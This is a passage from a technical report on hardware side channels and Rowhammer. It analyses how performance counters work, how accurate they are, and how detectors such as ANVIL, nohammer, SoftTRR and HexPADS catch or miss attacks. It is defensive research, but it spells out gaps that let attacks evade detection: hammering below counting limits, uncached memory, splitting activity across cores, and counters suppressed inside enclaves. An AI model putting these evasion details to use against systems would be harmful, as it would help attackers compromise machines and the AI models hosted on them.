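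Researchers have since found similar leaks in many parts of a GPU. Lin and colleagues cite attacks that recovered model parameters and the contents of a screen. One of them, *Leaky DNN* (2020), exploited the GPU's switching between programs. *NVBleed* (2025) exploited the links between GPUs in one server, so the two programs may not have to share a chip. Some attacks are harder on virtual GPUs, which divide one card between several virtual machines. NVIDIA's software allocates memory there only in large pages of 2 MB, which makes it difficult for one customer to displace another's entries in the caches used for address translation.

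*LeftoverLocals* (2024) recovered a language model's answers without measuring timing, by reading GPU memory that had not been cleared after an earlier program used it. Clearing the memory between programs fixes this isolation flaw. Timing leaks are harder to eliminate because caches improve performance by making some accesses faster than others.

Defences against Rowhammer can create new leaks. When memory pauses to refresh rows at risk, other programs have to wait, and they can measure the delay. *Not so refreshing* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) exploits refresh management on GPUs in this way. Bit flips may also leak data, because whether a bit flips depends partly on the neighbouring bits. Lin and colleagues observed this dependence on the A6000 and suggested that an attacker could use it to read a neighbour's data, but did not carry out such an attack.

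A cache attack must repeat its measurements many times and, between measurements, push data out of the cache or wait for the victim to do so. On a CPU, this causes cache misses at a rate that few ordinary programs sustain, and performance counters can record these misses.

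## What performance counters record and how accurate they are

A modern processor can count hundreds of kinds of event, including cache misses. The performance monitoring unit, a group of registers and circuits, does the counting. Manufacturers added it to help programmers find out why their software runs slowly, and security researchers adopted it later. An error of one per cent hardly matters to a programmer looking for a slow loop, but it can matter a great deal in a detector that relies on small differences between normal and malicious programs.

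### Many events, few counters

Each core has some fixed counters, which always count the same thing, such as completed instructions or clock cycles, and some programmable counters. Only the kernel, the part of the operating system with full control of the hardware, can choose which events the programmable counters count, but it can let ordinary programs read the results.

*The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (Das, Werner and colleagues, 2019) lists three fixed and four programmable counters per core for the Intel chips of the time. According to Intel's manual, a Sandy Bridge core has eight programmable counters, but when two threads share the core, each can use only four. Newer chips offer slightly more. Intel's event list for its Xeon 6 server processors shows four fixed and eight programmable counters, and AMD (2024) documents six for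 each thread of its Zen 5 processors. A detector may have fewer available, because many memory events on the Xeon 6 can be counted on only four of the eight programmable counters, and some AMD events that rise quickly need two counters each.

A tool that needs more events than there are counters makes the events take turns. It counts each one for part of the time and scales the result up:

estimated count = recorded count × total time ÷ time on the counter

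Having events take turns on a counter works well for steady activity and badly for short bursts. Suppose two events alternate on one counter every 4 milliseconds, and a program causes 40,000 cache misses within 2 milliseconds. If the counter is counting cache misses during the burst, the tool doubles the count and reports 80,000. If it is counting the other event, the tool reports none. Ratios such as misses per instruction also become less accurate, because the misses and instructions may be counted at different moments. Counting a few events continuously is probably better for catching short attacks than rotating through a dozen.

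### Polling and interrupts

The simplest way to use a counter is polling, in which software reads the counter at regular intervals and subtracts the previous reading. Herath and Fogh (2015), in *These are Not Your Grand Daddy's CPU Performance Counters*, measured a slowdown of only about 0.3% for counting without interrupts.

However, each reading averages over the whole polling interval, which can hide a short attack. The worst-case attack calculated earlier, with 9,600 activations in 0.44 milliseconds, causes almost 22 million cache misses a second while it lasts. If the software polls every 10 milliseconds and nothing else causes misses, the average is less than one million a second, a rate that many harmless programs reach.

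Alternatively, software can request an interrupt after every *n* events. It sets the counter to *n* below its overflow value. When the counter overflows, the processor pauses the program and runs a kernel routine, which can also read the other counters. The counters are therefore read more often when events are frequent, and a program that causes few misses causes few interrupts.

A smaller *n* allows earlier detection but uses more processor time. Herath and Fogh report that an interrupt takes up to 530 nanoseconds, before any analysis of the data, and that 30 seconds of hammering causes about a billion last-level cache misses. Interrupting at every miss would therefore take up to 530 seconds of processor time. With *n* = 10,000, the interrupts would take less than 0.2% of the time, but the first would come just too late to stop an attack that needs 9,600 activations. With *n* = 1,000, the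 first would come early enough, and the interrupts would take up to about 1.8% of the time while the hammering continues. Harmless programs with many cache misses would have a similar overhead.

The interval between readings also affects accuracy. In 2018 the security company Trend Micro tested an alarm for cache side-channel attacks that went off when more than 99% of requests to the last-level cache were misses. With a reading every 10,000 events, playing a 4K video caused false alarms on both of the physical machines tested. With a reading every 20,000 events, those false alarms stopped, but the detector missed one of the attacks on a virtual machine.

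An interrupt does not stop the processor immediately. Modern cores work on many instructions at once and not strictly in order, so more events occur before the interrupt takes effect. This delay is called skid. In an example from Das and colleagues, the software requests an interrupt after six events, but the counter has reached eight by the time the interrupt takes effect, a skid of two. They found that the skid varied at every setting they tried. Two extra events barely affect a count of 10,000 cache misses, but skid also prevents the software from reliably identifying which instruction caused the event.

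### Precise sampling

Precise sampling avoids most of this uncertainty by having the processor record the details of an event. When the counter overflows, the processor writes a record containing the address of the instruction that caused the event to memory. For some events, the record also contains the address of the data that the instruction accessed.

On the Xeon 6, Intel offers this for loads (instructions that read memory) that missed the last-level cache. Another event samples loads at random and records those that took longer than a chosen number of clock cycles, along with the delay. AMD has a comparable feature called instruction-based sampling.

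The data address helps distinguish a program that is hammering from one that is reading through a large file, even when both have the same number of cache misses. Samples from the hammering program keep coming from the same few rows, while samples from the other come from many different addresses. ANVIL, the 2016 detector by Aweke and colleagues, relied on this difference.

Intel's records contain virtual addresses, so the detector must translate an address into a physical one with the page tables before it can find the DRAM row. It must then work out the row from how the memory controller distributes physical addresses over banks and rows. The attack tools in *FLIPPYRAM* often failed at this second step, but it is easier for a defender, because an administrator can work out the layout once for each type of machine and reuse it.

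### What each event can suggest

All of the available events also occur when there is no attack. The table lists the ones that matter most for the attacks in the previous sections and for return-oriented programming, a software attack that researchers have often tried to detect with counters.

| Event | Attacks that can raise it | Ordinary causes |
|---|---|---|
| Last-level cache misses | Rowhammer from a processor core, cache side channels | video encoding and playback, frequent memory allocation, any work on data larger than the cache, such as running a language model |
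| Cache-flush instructions | Rowhammer and side channels that flush the cache | mainly device drivers and other system software |
| Mispredicted branches | Spectre, return-oriented programming | code whose decisions depend on irregular data, web browsers |
| Completed instructions | little by themselves, but a low number for each cache miss or mispredicted return is suspicious | programs that spend most of their time waiting for memory |

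Cache flushes are the most specific sign of an attack in the table, because few ordinary programs need them. AMD provides an event that counts flush instructions within each core, so software can attribute them to a program. Intel also has an event for flushes issued by the cores, but a unit outside the cores counts them, which makes attribution harder. A low flush count doesn't rule out an attack, since the JavaScript attack used no flush instructions.

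A branch is mispredicted when the processor guesses wrongly which instructions come next. Spectre, a side-channel attack made public in 2018, causes such wrong guesses. The processor then briefly runs instructions that it should have skipped, and these leave traces in the cache from which the attacker can infer secret data. Spectre may therefore raise the counts of both mispredicted branches and cache misses.

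In return-oriented programming, an attacker makes a program run short pieces of its own code in an order its programmers never intended. Each piece ends in a return instruction without a matching call, so the processor usually mispredicts where the return leads. A detector proposed in 2016 looked for six mispredicted returns within a very small number of instructions (18 instructions in one test by Das and colleagues). The number of mispredicted returns alone would not have been enough. Herath and Fogh give about 400,000 in 30 seconds as a bad case for the load on a detector.

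Instruction counts also help detect Rowhammer. A hammering loop does little except access memory and clear the cache, so it completes few instructions per cache miss. But a database that looks up scattered records can have a similar ratio. The trained detectors described later in this report learn combinations of several events instead of relying on one ratio.

### Sources of error

Das and colleagues measured the counters' error using small programs whose instructions they could count by hand. They ran each program 100 times on three generations of Intel processors (Sandy Bridge, Haswell and Skylake) and compared the counters with two software tools that followed the programs instruction by instruction. The tools gave the exact numbers. The counters were too high by at least one in every program, and sometimes by much more.

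One program, a loop, should have completed 2,000,007 instructions, but the counter showed 2,000,253. The surplus of 246 equalled the number of page faults, which occur when a program first uses a page of memory and the operating system has to supply it. Hardware interrupts, such as those from the regular timer, also inflate the count. Their number depends on what else the machine is doing, so the same program with the same input can produce different counts in two runs, which Das and colleagues call non-determinism.

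A surplus of 246 in two million is about 0.01%. An earlier study found that instruction counts for standard test programs differed by about 1% between x86 processors, and by less than 0.002% after correcting for known causes. One possible correction is to subtract the number of hardware interrupts. Intel and AMD both provide an event for counting these, but using it takes up one of the few available counters.

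Other discrepancies are far larger. When a single instruction wrote to memory a million times, the software tools reported 1,000,007 instructions and the hardware counter recorded 253. The hardware apparently counts such a repeated instruction once, and most of the 253 came from page faults. This is a difference in definition more than a measurement error, and Intel now lists a separate event for the repetitions. A detector could still give wrong results if its designers assumed that the count reflects the amount of work done.

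Counters can also combine events from different programs, because they count whatever runs on the core and the operating system may switch between programs thousands of times a minute. To measure one program, the software must save its counts at every switch and restore them when the program resumes. Das and colleagues found published detectors that only checked which program was running when an interrupt arrived. Such a detector attributes some of one program's events to another and loses some that occurred just before a switch. Counting everything on the machine avoids this problem, but then the detector cannot identify which program to stop.

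Counts also depend on the measuring tool, because tools start and stop the counters at different points and filter out noise differently. One comparison found that the set-up alone could change a count by several thousand instructions. That difference is trivial for a program that runs for minutes, but it can be larger than the true count for a short piece of code.

Results may not carry over from one processor to another. A few events, such as completed instructions, have the same definition on all recent Intel chips, but most cache events depend on the model. Trend Micro could count loads that missed the last-level cache on only one of its two physical test machines, although a more general cache-miss event worked on both. Definitions can also vary within one chip. Intel's Arrow Lake processors combine three core designs, and Intel lists events separately for each, so a detector may have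 to adjust its rule when a program moves to a different type of core.

### How much the errors matter for detection

Das and colleagues also reviewed how papers from the previous decade had dealt with these problems, covering 56 much-cited papers from fields such as performance analysis and power modelling, and 41 from security. In performance analysis, high-performance computing and operating-system research, more than 45% of the papers advised against using counters, mostly because the counts varied or because events differed between processors. All 41 security papers recommended using counters. Only four of these acknowledged non-determinism, and none tried to correct for it.

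The two groups differ partly because of how Das and colleagues chose the papers. They picked the 56 from work that mentioned non-determinism and the 41 from work that used counters for security. They also classed a security paper as recommending counters if its main method used them. But the finding about the 41 papers does not depend on the comparison, and four out of 41 is very few for a field in which some methods rely on differences of a few per cent.

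Two experiments tested the consequences. In one, Das and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise malware from counter readings taken every 512,000 instructions, with and without saving the counts when the operating system switched programs. They measured accuracy with the F-measure, which combines missed and false detections and equals 1 for a perfect result. Saving the counts raised the average only slightly, from 0.87 to 0.89, when the task was to separate malware from harmless programs. When the task was to tell 14 malware families and a web browser apart, it raised one classifier's average from 0.75 to 0.82 and that classifier's result for one family from 0.62 to 0.94.

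One malware sample went through 11,735 program switches in a minute, which could have spoiled about 15% of its readings. Careful measurement did not make its family easier to recognise, probably because it behaved much like two other families.

The other experiment tested the detector for return-oriented programming, which performed worse when the counter interrupted the processor more often. With an interrupt after every six mispredicted returns, the detector recognised 19.2% of the opportunities to catch the attack. This fell to 11.7% with an interrupt after every three, 9.2% after every two, and zero after every one. Das and colleagues attribute the decline to skid and to the instructions that each interrupt adds to the count.

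The detector was already weak, missing four-fifths of the opportunities even at its best setting. The signal was also very small. A typical attack of this kind has only 12 or 13 return instructions, so a few extra counts can hide it completely. Rowhammer needs thousands of activations, so errors of this size should matter much less. This is an inference from the sizes involved, because Das and colleagues did not test Rowhammer or measure the accuracy of cache-miss counts.

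They concluded that counters were too fragile to rely on alone for detecting malware and similar attacks. They also showed that an attacker can deliberately distort the counts, which is a more serious problem than random error because averaging many readings does not remove it.

### What core counters do not record

A cache-miss count does not show which DRAM rows the requests opened. An 8 KB row holds 128 cache lines of 64 bytes, so a program that reads memory in order may cause only one row activation for every 128 misses, while a hammering program causes about one per miss. Two programs with the same miss count can therefore differ in activations by a factor of about 128.

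Counters in the memory controller provide part of the missing information. On Zen 5, AMD has events that count the activate commands on each memory channel and the times the controller closes a row because of a row conflict. Intel has similar events for activations. A high number of activations per read would rule out a program that reads memory in order, but not one that looks up random entries in a large table. AMD's activation event can't be filtered by row, so 100,000 activations of one row give the same count as one activation each of 100,000 rows. These counters also combine the traffic of all programs, and they cannot include the refreshes inside the memory chip that Half-Double exploits.

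Intel's general cache-miss event counts only cacheable requests from the processor's cores, so it also leaves out traffic from network cards and other devices. To cover devices, a detector can use the activation counts in the memory controller or the counters in the input and output units of Intel's server processors. Loads from memory marked as uncacheable have their own event on the Xeon 6, which a detector would need to monitor separately.

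Some code can run without being counted. Trend Micro notes that Intel's SGX enclaves, which are protected areas of memory that even the operating system cannot read, may suppress the counters while their code runs. Trend Micro still expected to detect one attack on enclaves, because the part of the attack that measured the cache ran outside the enclave, but it had not fully tested this. Herath and Fogh point out that anyone who already controls the kernel can switch the counters off with a few instructions. Many cloud virtual machines give customers no access to the counters.

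For AI systems, the largest gap in what CPU counters record is activity in graphics card memory. In GPUHammer and the attacks that followed it, the GPU hammers its own memory, so the CPU's cache-miss and memory-controller counters do not record the activations that flip the bits.

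## Detecting Rowhammer from cache misses and sampled addresses

ANVIL, a detector Aweke and colleagues presented in 2016, combines a count of cache misses with sampled addresses. Sampling takes more processor time than counting, so ANVIL samples addresses only when the miss count is high. Its settings are based on measurements of real attacks on DDR3 memory, so they can be recalculated for newer memory.

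Computer manufacturers were relying on stopgaps at the time. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, Apple, HP and Lenovo had halved the refresh window to 32 milliseconds, and Google had blocked the cache-flush instruction in the Chrome browser's sandbox. *ANVIL* (2016) describes attacks that overcame both measures. The fastest took only 15 milliseconds, short enough to fit within the halved window. Aweke and colleagues also found a way to force cache misses without the flush instruction.

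### From a miss count to a refreshed row

ANVIL is a kernel module that works in periods of 6 milliseconds. In the counting stage, it counts last-level cache misses for one period. If there are 20,000 or fewer, it starts a new count. If there are more, it spends the next period in the sampling stage, in which the processor records the data addresses of a small selection of the accesses that miss the cache. Aweke and colleagues set the rate at 5,000 samples a second, or 30 per period.

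ANVIL works out each sample's physical address, then its bank and row. It checks whether one row appears unusually often. Thirty samples are enough for a rough estimate. If there were 88,000 misses in the period and half the samples came from one row, the program accessed that row about 44,000 times.

A program that uses one row heavily may still be harmless if the row stays open. ANVIL therefore treats the accesses as hammering only if it also finds samples from other rows of the same bank, because hammering normally requires accessing those too.

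If a row fails both checks, ANVIL reads from the rows next to it. Opening a row recharges its cells, so an ordinary read works as a refresh. The software must first remove the data from the caches so that the read reaches DRAM.

This response, called selective refresh, suits a detector whose alarms are often uncertain. A needless refresh takes only one memory access per row, whereas stopping a harmless program could destroy hours of work. However, the attacking program keeps running and can try again, so the detector has to catch every attempt. Each refresh also slightly disturbs nearby rows, an effect that Half-Double exploits in TRR. But ANVIL can raise an alarm only about once every 12 milliseconds, so its refreshes add far too few activations to flip a bit.

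### Where the alarm level comes from

The limit of 20,000 misses comes from double-sided hammering, which needed the fewest accesses in Aweke and colleagues' measurements, 220,000. The slowest attack that can succeed spreads them evenly over the 64-millisecond refresh window:

220,000 × 6 ms ÷ 64 ms ≈ 20,600 accesses in each period

Rounding down gives 20,000. A faster attack exceeds the limit by more. The one that flipped a bit after 15 milliseconds made about 88,000 accesses in each period.

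The 15 milliseconds also limit how long the periods can be. Counting and sampling together take 12 milliseconds. An attack can start partway through a counting period and cause just under 20,000 misses before the period ends, which takes the fast attack about 1.4 milliseconds. ANVIL would then notice the attack in the next counting period and identify the row about 13.4 milliseconds after the attack began. That leaves about 1.6 milliseconds to analyse the samples and refresh the victim.

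Many ordinary programs exceed the limit of 20,000 misses in 6 milliseconds. Each miss fetches a 64-byte cache line, so the limit amounts to about 213 MB per second, around one-sixtieth of the roughly 12.8 GB per second that a single channel of common DDR3 memory can deliver. The counting stage can rule out programs that hardly use memory, but it can't distinguish an attack from a program that processes a lot of data.

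### Results on DDR3

Aweke and colleagues tested ANVIL on a machine with an Intel Sandy Bridge processor and DDR3 memory. They ran two attacks, one with the flush instruction and one without, each under light load and alongside memory-intensive programs. ANVIL detected the attacks within 12 to 35 milliseconds on average, and no bits flipped. The longer times would have been too late for an attack that needs 15 milliseconds, but they occurred with the attack that avoids the flush instruction, which is slower because it needs extra accesses to push its data out of the cache.

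*ANVIL* reports that its detector slowed SPEC2006, a standard set of demanding programs, by 1.17% on average and 3.18% at most. The false positive rate was less than 1%, and each false alarm led only to a few unnecessary reads.

Four of the programs that use memory most heavily exceeded the limit in 95% to 99% of the counting periods. For these programs, the counting stage avoided almost no sampling, and ANVIL spent nearly half its time sampling. The low false positive rate therefore came mainly from the address checks. The slowdown stayed small even for these programs because each sample takes little time. At the 530 nanoseconds per interrupt that Herath and Fogh measured, 5,000 samples a second take less than 0.3% of one core's time.

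These are good results for the memory of 2016, but the tests used attacks that hammered at full speed. A fast attack causes a large share of all misses, so it appears in many of the samples. An attack that makes only the minimum number of accesses is harder to find, especially while another program is busy.

### Thirty samples and a lower flip threshold

If the processor picks samples at random from all cache misses, the expected number of samples from an attack is 30 times the attack's share of those misses. The table shows this number for several attacks that run alongside a busy program with 300,000 misses in the same 6 milliseconds, or about 3.2 GB per second of memory traffic.

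| Attack | Its accesses in 6 ms | Expected samples out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 220,000 accesses in 15 ms | 88,000 | 6.8 |
| 220,000 accesses in 64 ms | 20,600 | 1.9 |
| 110,000 accesses in 64 ms | 10,300 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 accesses in 64 ms | 940 | 0.09 |

A fast attack on the original DDR3 memory stands out, with three or four samples from each of its two rows. The slowest attack that could succeed on the same memory yields about one sample from each row, too few to show that either row is unusual.

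The last row of the table uses a threshold of 10,000, close to the lowest figures for DDR4. In about nine sampling periods out of ten, none of the 30 samples would come from the attack. Even if all 940 accesses went to one row, that row would appear among the samples twice or more in only about 0.4% of periods. A harmless program that reads random addresses in 1 GB of memory, which is about 131,000 rows, would produce two samples from the same row in about 0.3% of periods. An alarm triggered by two samples from the same row would therefore be almost as likely without an attack as with one.

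The counting stage fails as well. On an otherwise idle machine, 940 misses are far below the limit of 20,000, so ANVIL would never start sampling. Lowering the limit to 900 would start sampling, but almost any active program would also exceed that limit, because 900 misses in 6 milliseconds is less than 10 MB per second.

Faster sampling can make up for some of this, but it takes more processor time. ANVIL would need 1,600 samples in 6 milliseconds, or about 267,000 a second, to get an average of five from 940 accesses among about 300,000. If each sample caused an interrupt of up to 530 nanoseconds, collecting them could take 14% of a core's time, and ANVIL would still have to work out the DRAM row of every address. Processors that store many records before they interrupt reduce the time spent on interrupts, but not the time spent working out rows. Adding up samples over several periods takes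 less processor time, but helps only if the attack stays on the same rows long enough.

A fast attack can finish in less than half a millisecond, but ANVIL needs 12 milliseconds to respond. If each stage lasted only 0.2 milliseconds, collecting 30 samples in each would require 150,000 samples a second, and the kernel would have to start a new stage 5,000 times a second. In practice TRR gives a detector more time, but the access patterns that get past TRR make each row stand out less.

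Aweke and colleagues also tested settings for more vulnerable memory, with a threshold of 110,000 accesses, half the original, and concluded that the approach could protect future systems. That conclusion is reasonable for a change of that size. By the arithmetic above, the counting limit would fall from 20,000 to about 10,000, and a busy machine would produce half as many useful samples. But a threshold of 10,000 activations is 22 times lower than the original, and a modest change to ANVIL's settings cannot make up that difference.

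### What ANVIL has to know about the memory

Even a detector that always found the aggressor row would need to know which rows are next to it. The memory controller's row numbers don't reliably show this, because the chip may place a numbered row somewhere else internally, and manufacturers keep that arrangement confidential. In *The Price of Secrecy* (2022), Saroiu, Wolman and Cojocar of Microsoft describe this secrecy as a source of vulnerabilities, inefficiency and overhead for defences in the memory controller. Software defences have the same problem.

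The physical arrangement of rows can differ considerably from their numbering. The survey by Zhang and colleagues cites server modules in which the two halves of one numbered row are in different physical rows. In some modules of LPDDR4, the low-power memory used in phones and laptops, two consecutive row numbers refer to the same physical row. On such a module, ANVIL could identify the aggressor correctly but refresh the wrong rows, and the mistake would not appear in its records.

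A defender can find which rows are physically adjacent by hammering a module before putting it into use and noting where bits flip. Loughlin, Saroiu and colleagues note in *Stop! Hammer Time* (2021) that researchers have already inferred the arrangement of rows this way. This method works only for modules whose bits flip during the test, and the results may not apply to another type of module.

ANVIL also refreshes only nearby rows, but flips can now occur up to six rows from the hammered row, so a safe response must refresh twelve rows instead of two. At about 50 nanoseconds each, these refreshes still take well under a microsecond of memory time, so distance alone is a minor problem once the arrangement of the rows is known.

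A more serious gap is that ANVIL's counters miss traffic from network cards and other devices. Loughlin and colleagues consider this a particular concern for cloud providers, whose customers can cause such traffic over the network.

One proposed detector, RADAR, avoids this gap by picking up the radio signals that memory gives off. Whichever component does the hammering, it leaves a pattern around the memory's clock frequency, and a neural network learns to recognise it. However, the receiver cost $299 and its antenna had to be in a particular position for each computer, which makes RADAR impractical for a data centre.

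Later attacks escaped ANVIL, and Fiedler, Juffinger and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Band-Aid*, accordingly describe it as unable to detect every variation of Rowhammer.

### Counting without addresses

A few months after ANVIL appeared, Linux developers discussed a simpler defence that counted cache misses but did not sample addresses. Machek (2016), in *rowhammer protection*, developed it as a kernel module called nohammer. According to *Defending against Rowhammer in the kernel* (2016), an article from the Linux news site LWN, the module stopped the processor core for 64 milliseconds when the rate of cache misses exceeded one eighth of the theoretical maximum. This was long enough for the memory to refresh every row.

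Without addresses, nohammer could not distinguish misses in one row from misses spread across a million. Daniel Gruss, who wrote the JavaScript attack described earlier, objected in the same discussion that many applications cause more cache misses than Rowhammer, but in different rows. He suggested testing nohammer with video encoding and games.

The response to these false alarms slows programs severely. Suppose the maximum is one miss every 50 nanoseconds, which makes one eighth of it 160,000 misses in 64 milliseconds. The busy program from the table would reach that number in 3.2 milliseconds and then wait for 64. If this kept repeating, the program would run only about 5% of the time. ANVIL's false alarms on similar programs cause a few extra memory reads. Ingo Molnar, another kernel developer, suggested shorter and more frequent delays, which would make the computer respond faster but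 would still slow the program.

Rutland pointed out that any detector with separate counters for each core can overlook an attack divided among several cores, since they share the same DRAM and each causes only part of the cache misses. The module allowed for two attacking cores. With eight, the limit for each core would have to be so low that normal work would trigger it constantly. Adding the counts of all cores solves this but requires the cores to exchange data frequently.

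Rutland also warned that accesses to uncached memory cause no cache misses. Drammer, an attack on Android phones, used such memory. Machek tested whether the same was true of a type of store instruction meant to bypass the cache. The counter recorded only 61,271 misses while a loop of these stores ran for 11.6 seconds, which suggested that it did not count them. Machek later found that the stores were as fast as ordinary ones, so the data was probably in the cache, and the low count did not show that the counter had missed any memory traffic. A test of a counter therefore needs separate confirmation that the traffic reached memory.

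Machek had no vulnerable machine and did not test whether nohammer prevented bit flips. LWN judged it too early to call the module a useful defence.

### Watching only the rows beside page tables

*SoftTRR* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) kept ANVIL's selective refresh but replaced the performance counters. Its kernel module protects only page tables, the usual target of attacks that try to take over a machine, so it can monitor every row near a page table continuously instead of sampling.

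The SoftTRR module finds all page tables and every page of memory within six rows of a page table. In the page table entries for these nearby pages, it sets a bit that the processor requires to be zero. The next access to such a page causes a page fault, which hands control to the kernel. SoftTRR records the access, clears the bit so that the program can continue, and sets the bit again at the next tick of a one-millisecond timer. When it has recorded accesses in two different timer intervals, it refreshes the page table's row and resets the count.

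The settings again follow from the flip threshold. Zhang and colleagues assumed that a flip takes at least 20,000 activations in total, at about 50 nanoseconds each:

20,000 × 50 ns = 1 ms

If the limit is n, an attack can continue for at most n − 1 timer intervals before a refresh. With an interval of 1 millisecond and a limit of two, the maximum is 1 millisecond.

SoftTRR triggers a refresh whenever any program uses a nearby page in two intervals, and does little to distinguish attacks from normal use. Most of those programs are harmless, but a very large number of false alarms is acceptable because each one adds so little delay. In tests on a DDR4 machine, the average slowdown was at most 0.83%, less than ANVIL's, although the benchmarks and hardware were different.

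On each of three machines, two with DDR3 and one with DDR4, the researchers found 50 pages with bits they could flip reliably. They then used administrator rights to place page tables on those pages, which removed the hardest step of the attack. They hammered at each page for an hour and found no flips in the protected page tables.

SoftTRR's weak point is now the threshold it assumes. The worst-case attack calculated earlier takes about 0.44 milliseconds, so SoftTRR could act too late to stop it. The timer would have to run more than twice as often, but the prototype accepts only intervals in whole milliseconds.

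SoftTRR also protects only page tables. Extending it to a model's weights would mean monitoring the memory around perhaps 16 GB of data. Much of that memory would hold other parts of the same model, so normal use of the model would constantly cause page faults. Devices that access memory directly don't cause these faults, because they don't use the processor's page tables.

### Better counters and limits on memory access

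Loughlin and colleagues proposed a hardware change that would let software detect Rowhammer more reliably than ANVIL does. Intel's memory controllers can already interrupt the processor after a chosen number of activations on a memory channel, but the interrupt doesn't identify the row. Under the proposal, the interrupt would include the physical address that caused the latest activation. This method would cover traffic from devices as well as cores, and it would count activations directly instead of inferring them from cache misses.

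Interrupting after every 1,000 activations would still be a form of sampling. If each of the busy program's 300,000 misses caused an activation, then at that rate a 64-millisecond window would contain about 3.2 million activations. The interrupts would give about 3,200 addresses, and about ten of them would belong to an aggressor row with 10,000 activations. That is enough to stand out, and at 530 nanoseconds per interrupt the sampling would take about 2.7% of one core's time. But if an attack completed its 10,000 activations in half a millisecond, the detector would have to respond within that time, after only a few of the ten samples.

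The proposal also includes an instruction to refresh a chosen row, which would replace the flush and read that software uses now. Alternatively, the operating system could move the frequently used data to another row or lock it in the cache, so that accessing it no longer activates the aggressor. Loughlin and colleagues left measuring overhead and effectiveness to later work.

In Memory Band-Aid (2026), Fiedler and colleagues prevent Rowhammer without detecting it. They limit how fast each thread of an untrusted program can access each memory bank, so that the thread cannot reach the flip threshold within a refresh window. They cite a threshold of about 7,000 activations for 2025. At 64 bytes per access, that many accesses in 64 milliseconds is only 7 MB per second, or 14 MB per second for two aggressor rows. This low limit is tolerable because it applies to each bank separately, and 64 banks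 together could still deliver about 900 MB per second. Attacks that need more rows to get past TRR also need more accesses, which allows a higher limit.

Current processors can limit a program's total memory traffic, but not its traffic to each bank. A safe limit must therefore be low enough for the case where all the traffic goes to one bank. Fiedler and colleagues found that this made realistic programs up to 4.3 times slower. They estimated that limits for each bank, which would require minor hardware changes, would make typical desktop programs 0% to 9.4% slower and a loop that only reads memory up to 5.1 times slower.

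Such a limit has no false alarms because it doesn't involve classifying programs as malicious or harmless. However, it slows every untrusted program with heavy memory traffic. The tests used image editors, office software and a web browser, but no language models. A language model running on a CPU reads most of its weights for each token it produces, so its slowdown may be closer to the memory-reading loop's than to the desktop programs'.

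## Recognising attacks from instruction mixes and cache behaviour

ANVIL and the defences that followed it look for memory rows that a program opens too often. Other detectors compare several counts at once, such as cache misses, completed instructions and mispredicted branches, without using addresses. An attack loop mostly causes one kind of event over and over, so its mix of events differs from that of most programs. These detectors don't require information about how a memory chip arranges its rows, and one detector can look for Rowhammer, cache side channels and Spectre together.

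### From counts to features

A raw count is hard to interpret, because it depends on the speed of the processor and on how long the program actually ran. Most detectors therefore convert counts into features, the numbers that the detection rule takes as input. A common feature is a rate per thousand completed instructions:

misses per thousand instructions = 1,000 × cache misses ÷ completed instructions

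The same formula works for mispredicted branches. The table applies it to one second of a normal program and one second of an attack loop. The cache-miss counts come from *HexPADS* (Payer, 2016), which measured at most 101,000 misses a second in normal programs and more than 4 million in a Rowhammer program. The instruction and branch counts are illustrative assumptions.

| | Normal program | Attack loop |
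|---|---|---|
| Completed instructions | 2 billion | 40 million |
| Last-level cache misses | 101,000 | 4 million |
| Mispredicted branches | 10 million | 40,000 |
| Misses per thousand instructions | 0.05 | 100 |
| Mispredicted branches per thousand instructions | 5 | 1 |

The attack loop has 40 times as many misses as the normal program, but its miss rate is about 2,000 times higher because it spends most of its time waiting for memory. Its branch misprediction rate is lower because the loop keeps jumping back to the same place, which the processor soon predicts correctly.

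In *MaDMAN*, Polychronou, Thevenon and colleagues (2021) divided the number of new entries in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache of recently used address translations, by the number of data cache misses. This ratio may distinguish hammering from a database that looks up scattered records. When a normal program misses the data caches, it has often moved to a new page of memory, so it needs a new TLB entry too. An attack loop misses the caches constantly but stays on a few pages, whose translations remain in the TLB. The typical ratios for attacks and normal programs did not overlap. The difference is probably smaller on servers that use 2 MB pages, where one translation covers much more data.

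### From malware to hardware attacks

Researchers first used such features to find ordinary malware. Malware writers can change their code to get past a scanner, but the new version still has to do the same work, so it should cause similar events. Demme, Maycock and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection with Performance Counters*. They collected counts from 503 malicious and 210 harmless programs on Android and Linux, trained classifiers on about a third of the variants in each malware family, and tested them on the rest.

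Accuracy was close to 90% for some Android malware, with 3% false positives, but it varied considerably between families. With a false positive rate of up to 10%, the classifiers flagged 96.6% of the threads of AnserverBot, a family with 187 variants, but only 60.2% of BeanBot's. Rootkits, which hide an intruder's activity by interfering with normal programs, were harder to detect because they changed the counts only slightly.

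Demme and colleagues also tested a hardware attack, a cache side channel against an encryption library. They trained classifiers on 12 attack threads and 3,872 threads from benchmarks, web browsers, games and other desktop software, then tested them on about twice as many of each. The classifiers found every attack and raised no false alarms. However, the sample was small, and a detector that misses one attack in ten would still have about an 8% chance of catching all 24 attack threads. Every attack also used the same basic technique.

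These classifiers needed labelled examples of malware. *FortuneTeller* (Gulmezoglu, Moghimi and colleagues, 2019) recounts how Tang and colleagues removed that requirement in 2014. Tang's team trained a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples and treats everything outside it as suspicious. In 2015, Herath and Fogh proposed using counters to detect Rowhammer and cache side channels as well as rootkits.

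Hardware attacks are in one way easier to recognise than malware. A program that secretly records a phone's location can use the same functions as a map application, so its counts may look similar. But a Rowhammer program has to activate rows thousands of times, and a cache attack has to disturb the cache.

### A fixed signature for cache attacks

HexPADS, Payer's detector, reads the counters of every running program once a second and compares them with fixed rules. Its Rowhammer rule matches a program when more than 70% of its last-level cache accesses are misses, those misses exceed 500,000 a second, and its page faults have fallen to less than 1% of the number in the previous second. The first two conditions use averages over the last 60 readings. The third is included because page faults slow a program down, so an attack loop avoids them once it is running.

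Google's Rowhammer test program missed the cache on more than 90% of its accesses, and HexPADS detected it immediately after it started. The same rule detected two covert channels, in which two programs communicate secretly through the cache. The channels caused 1.5 million and 2.3 million cache misses a second. The rule cannot distinguish between the attacks, so HexPADS responds to all of them by slowing the program down.

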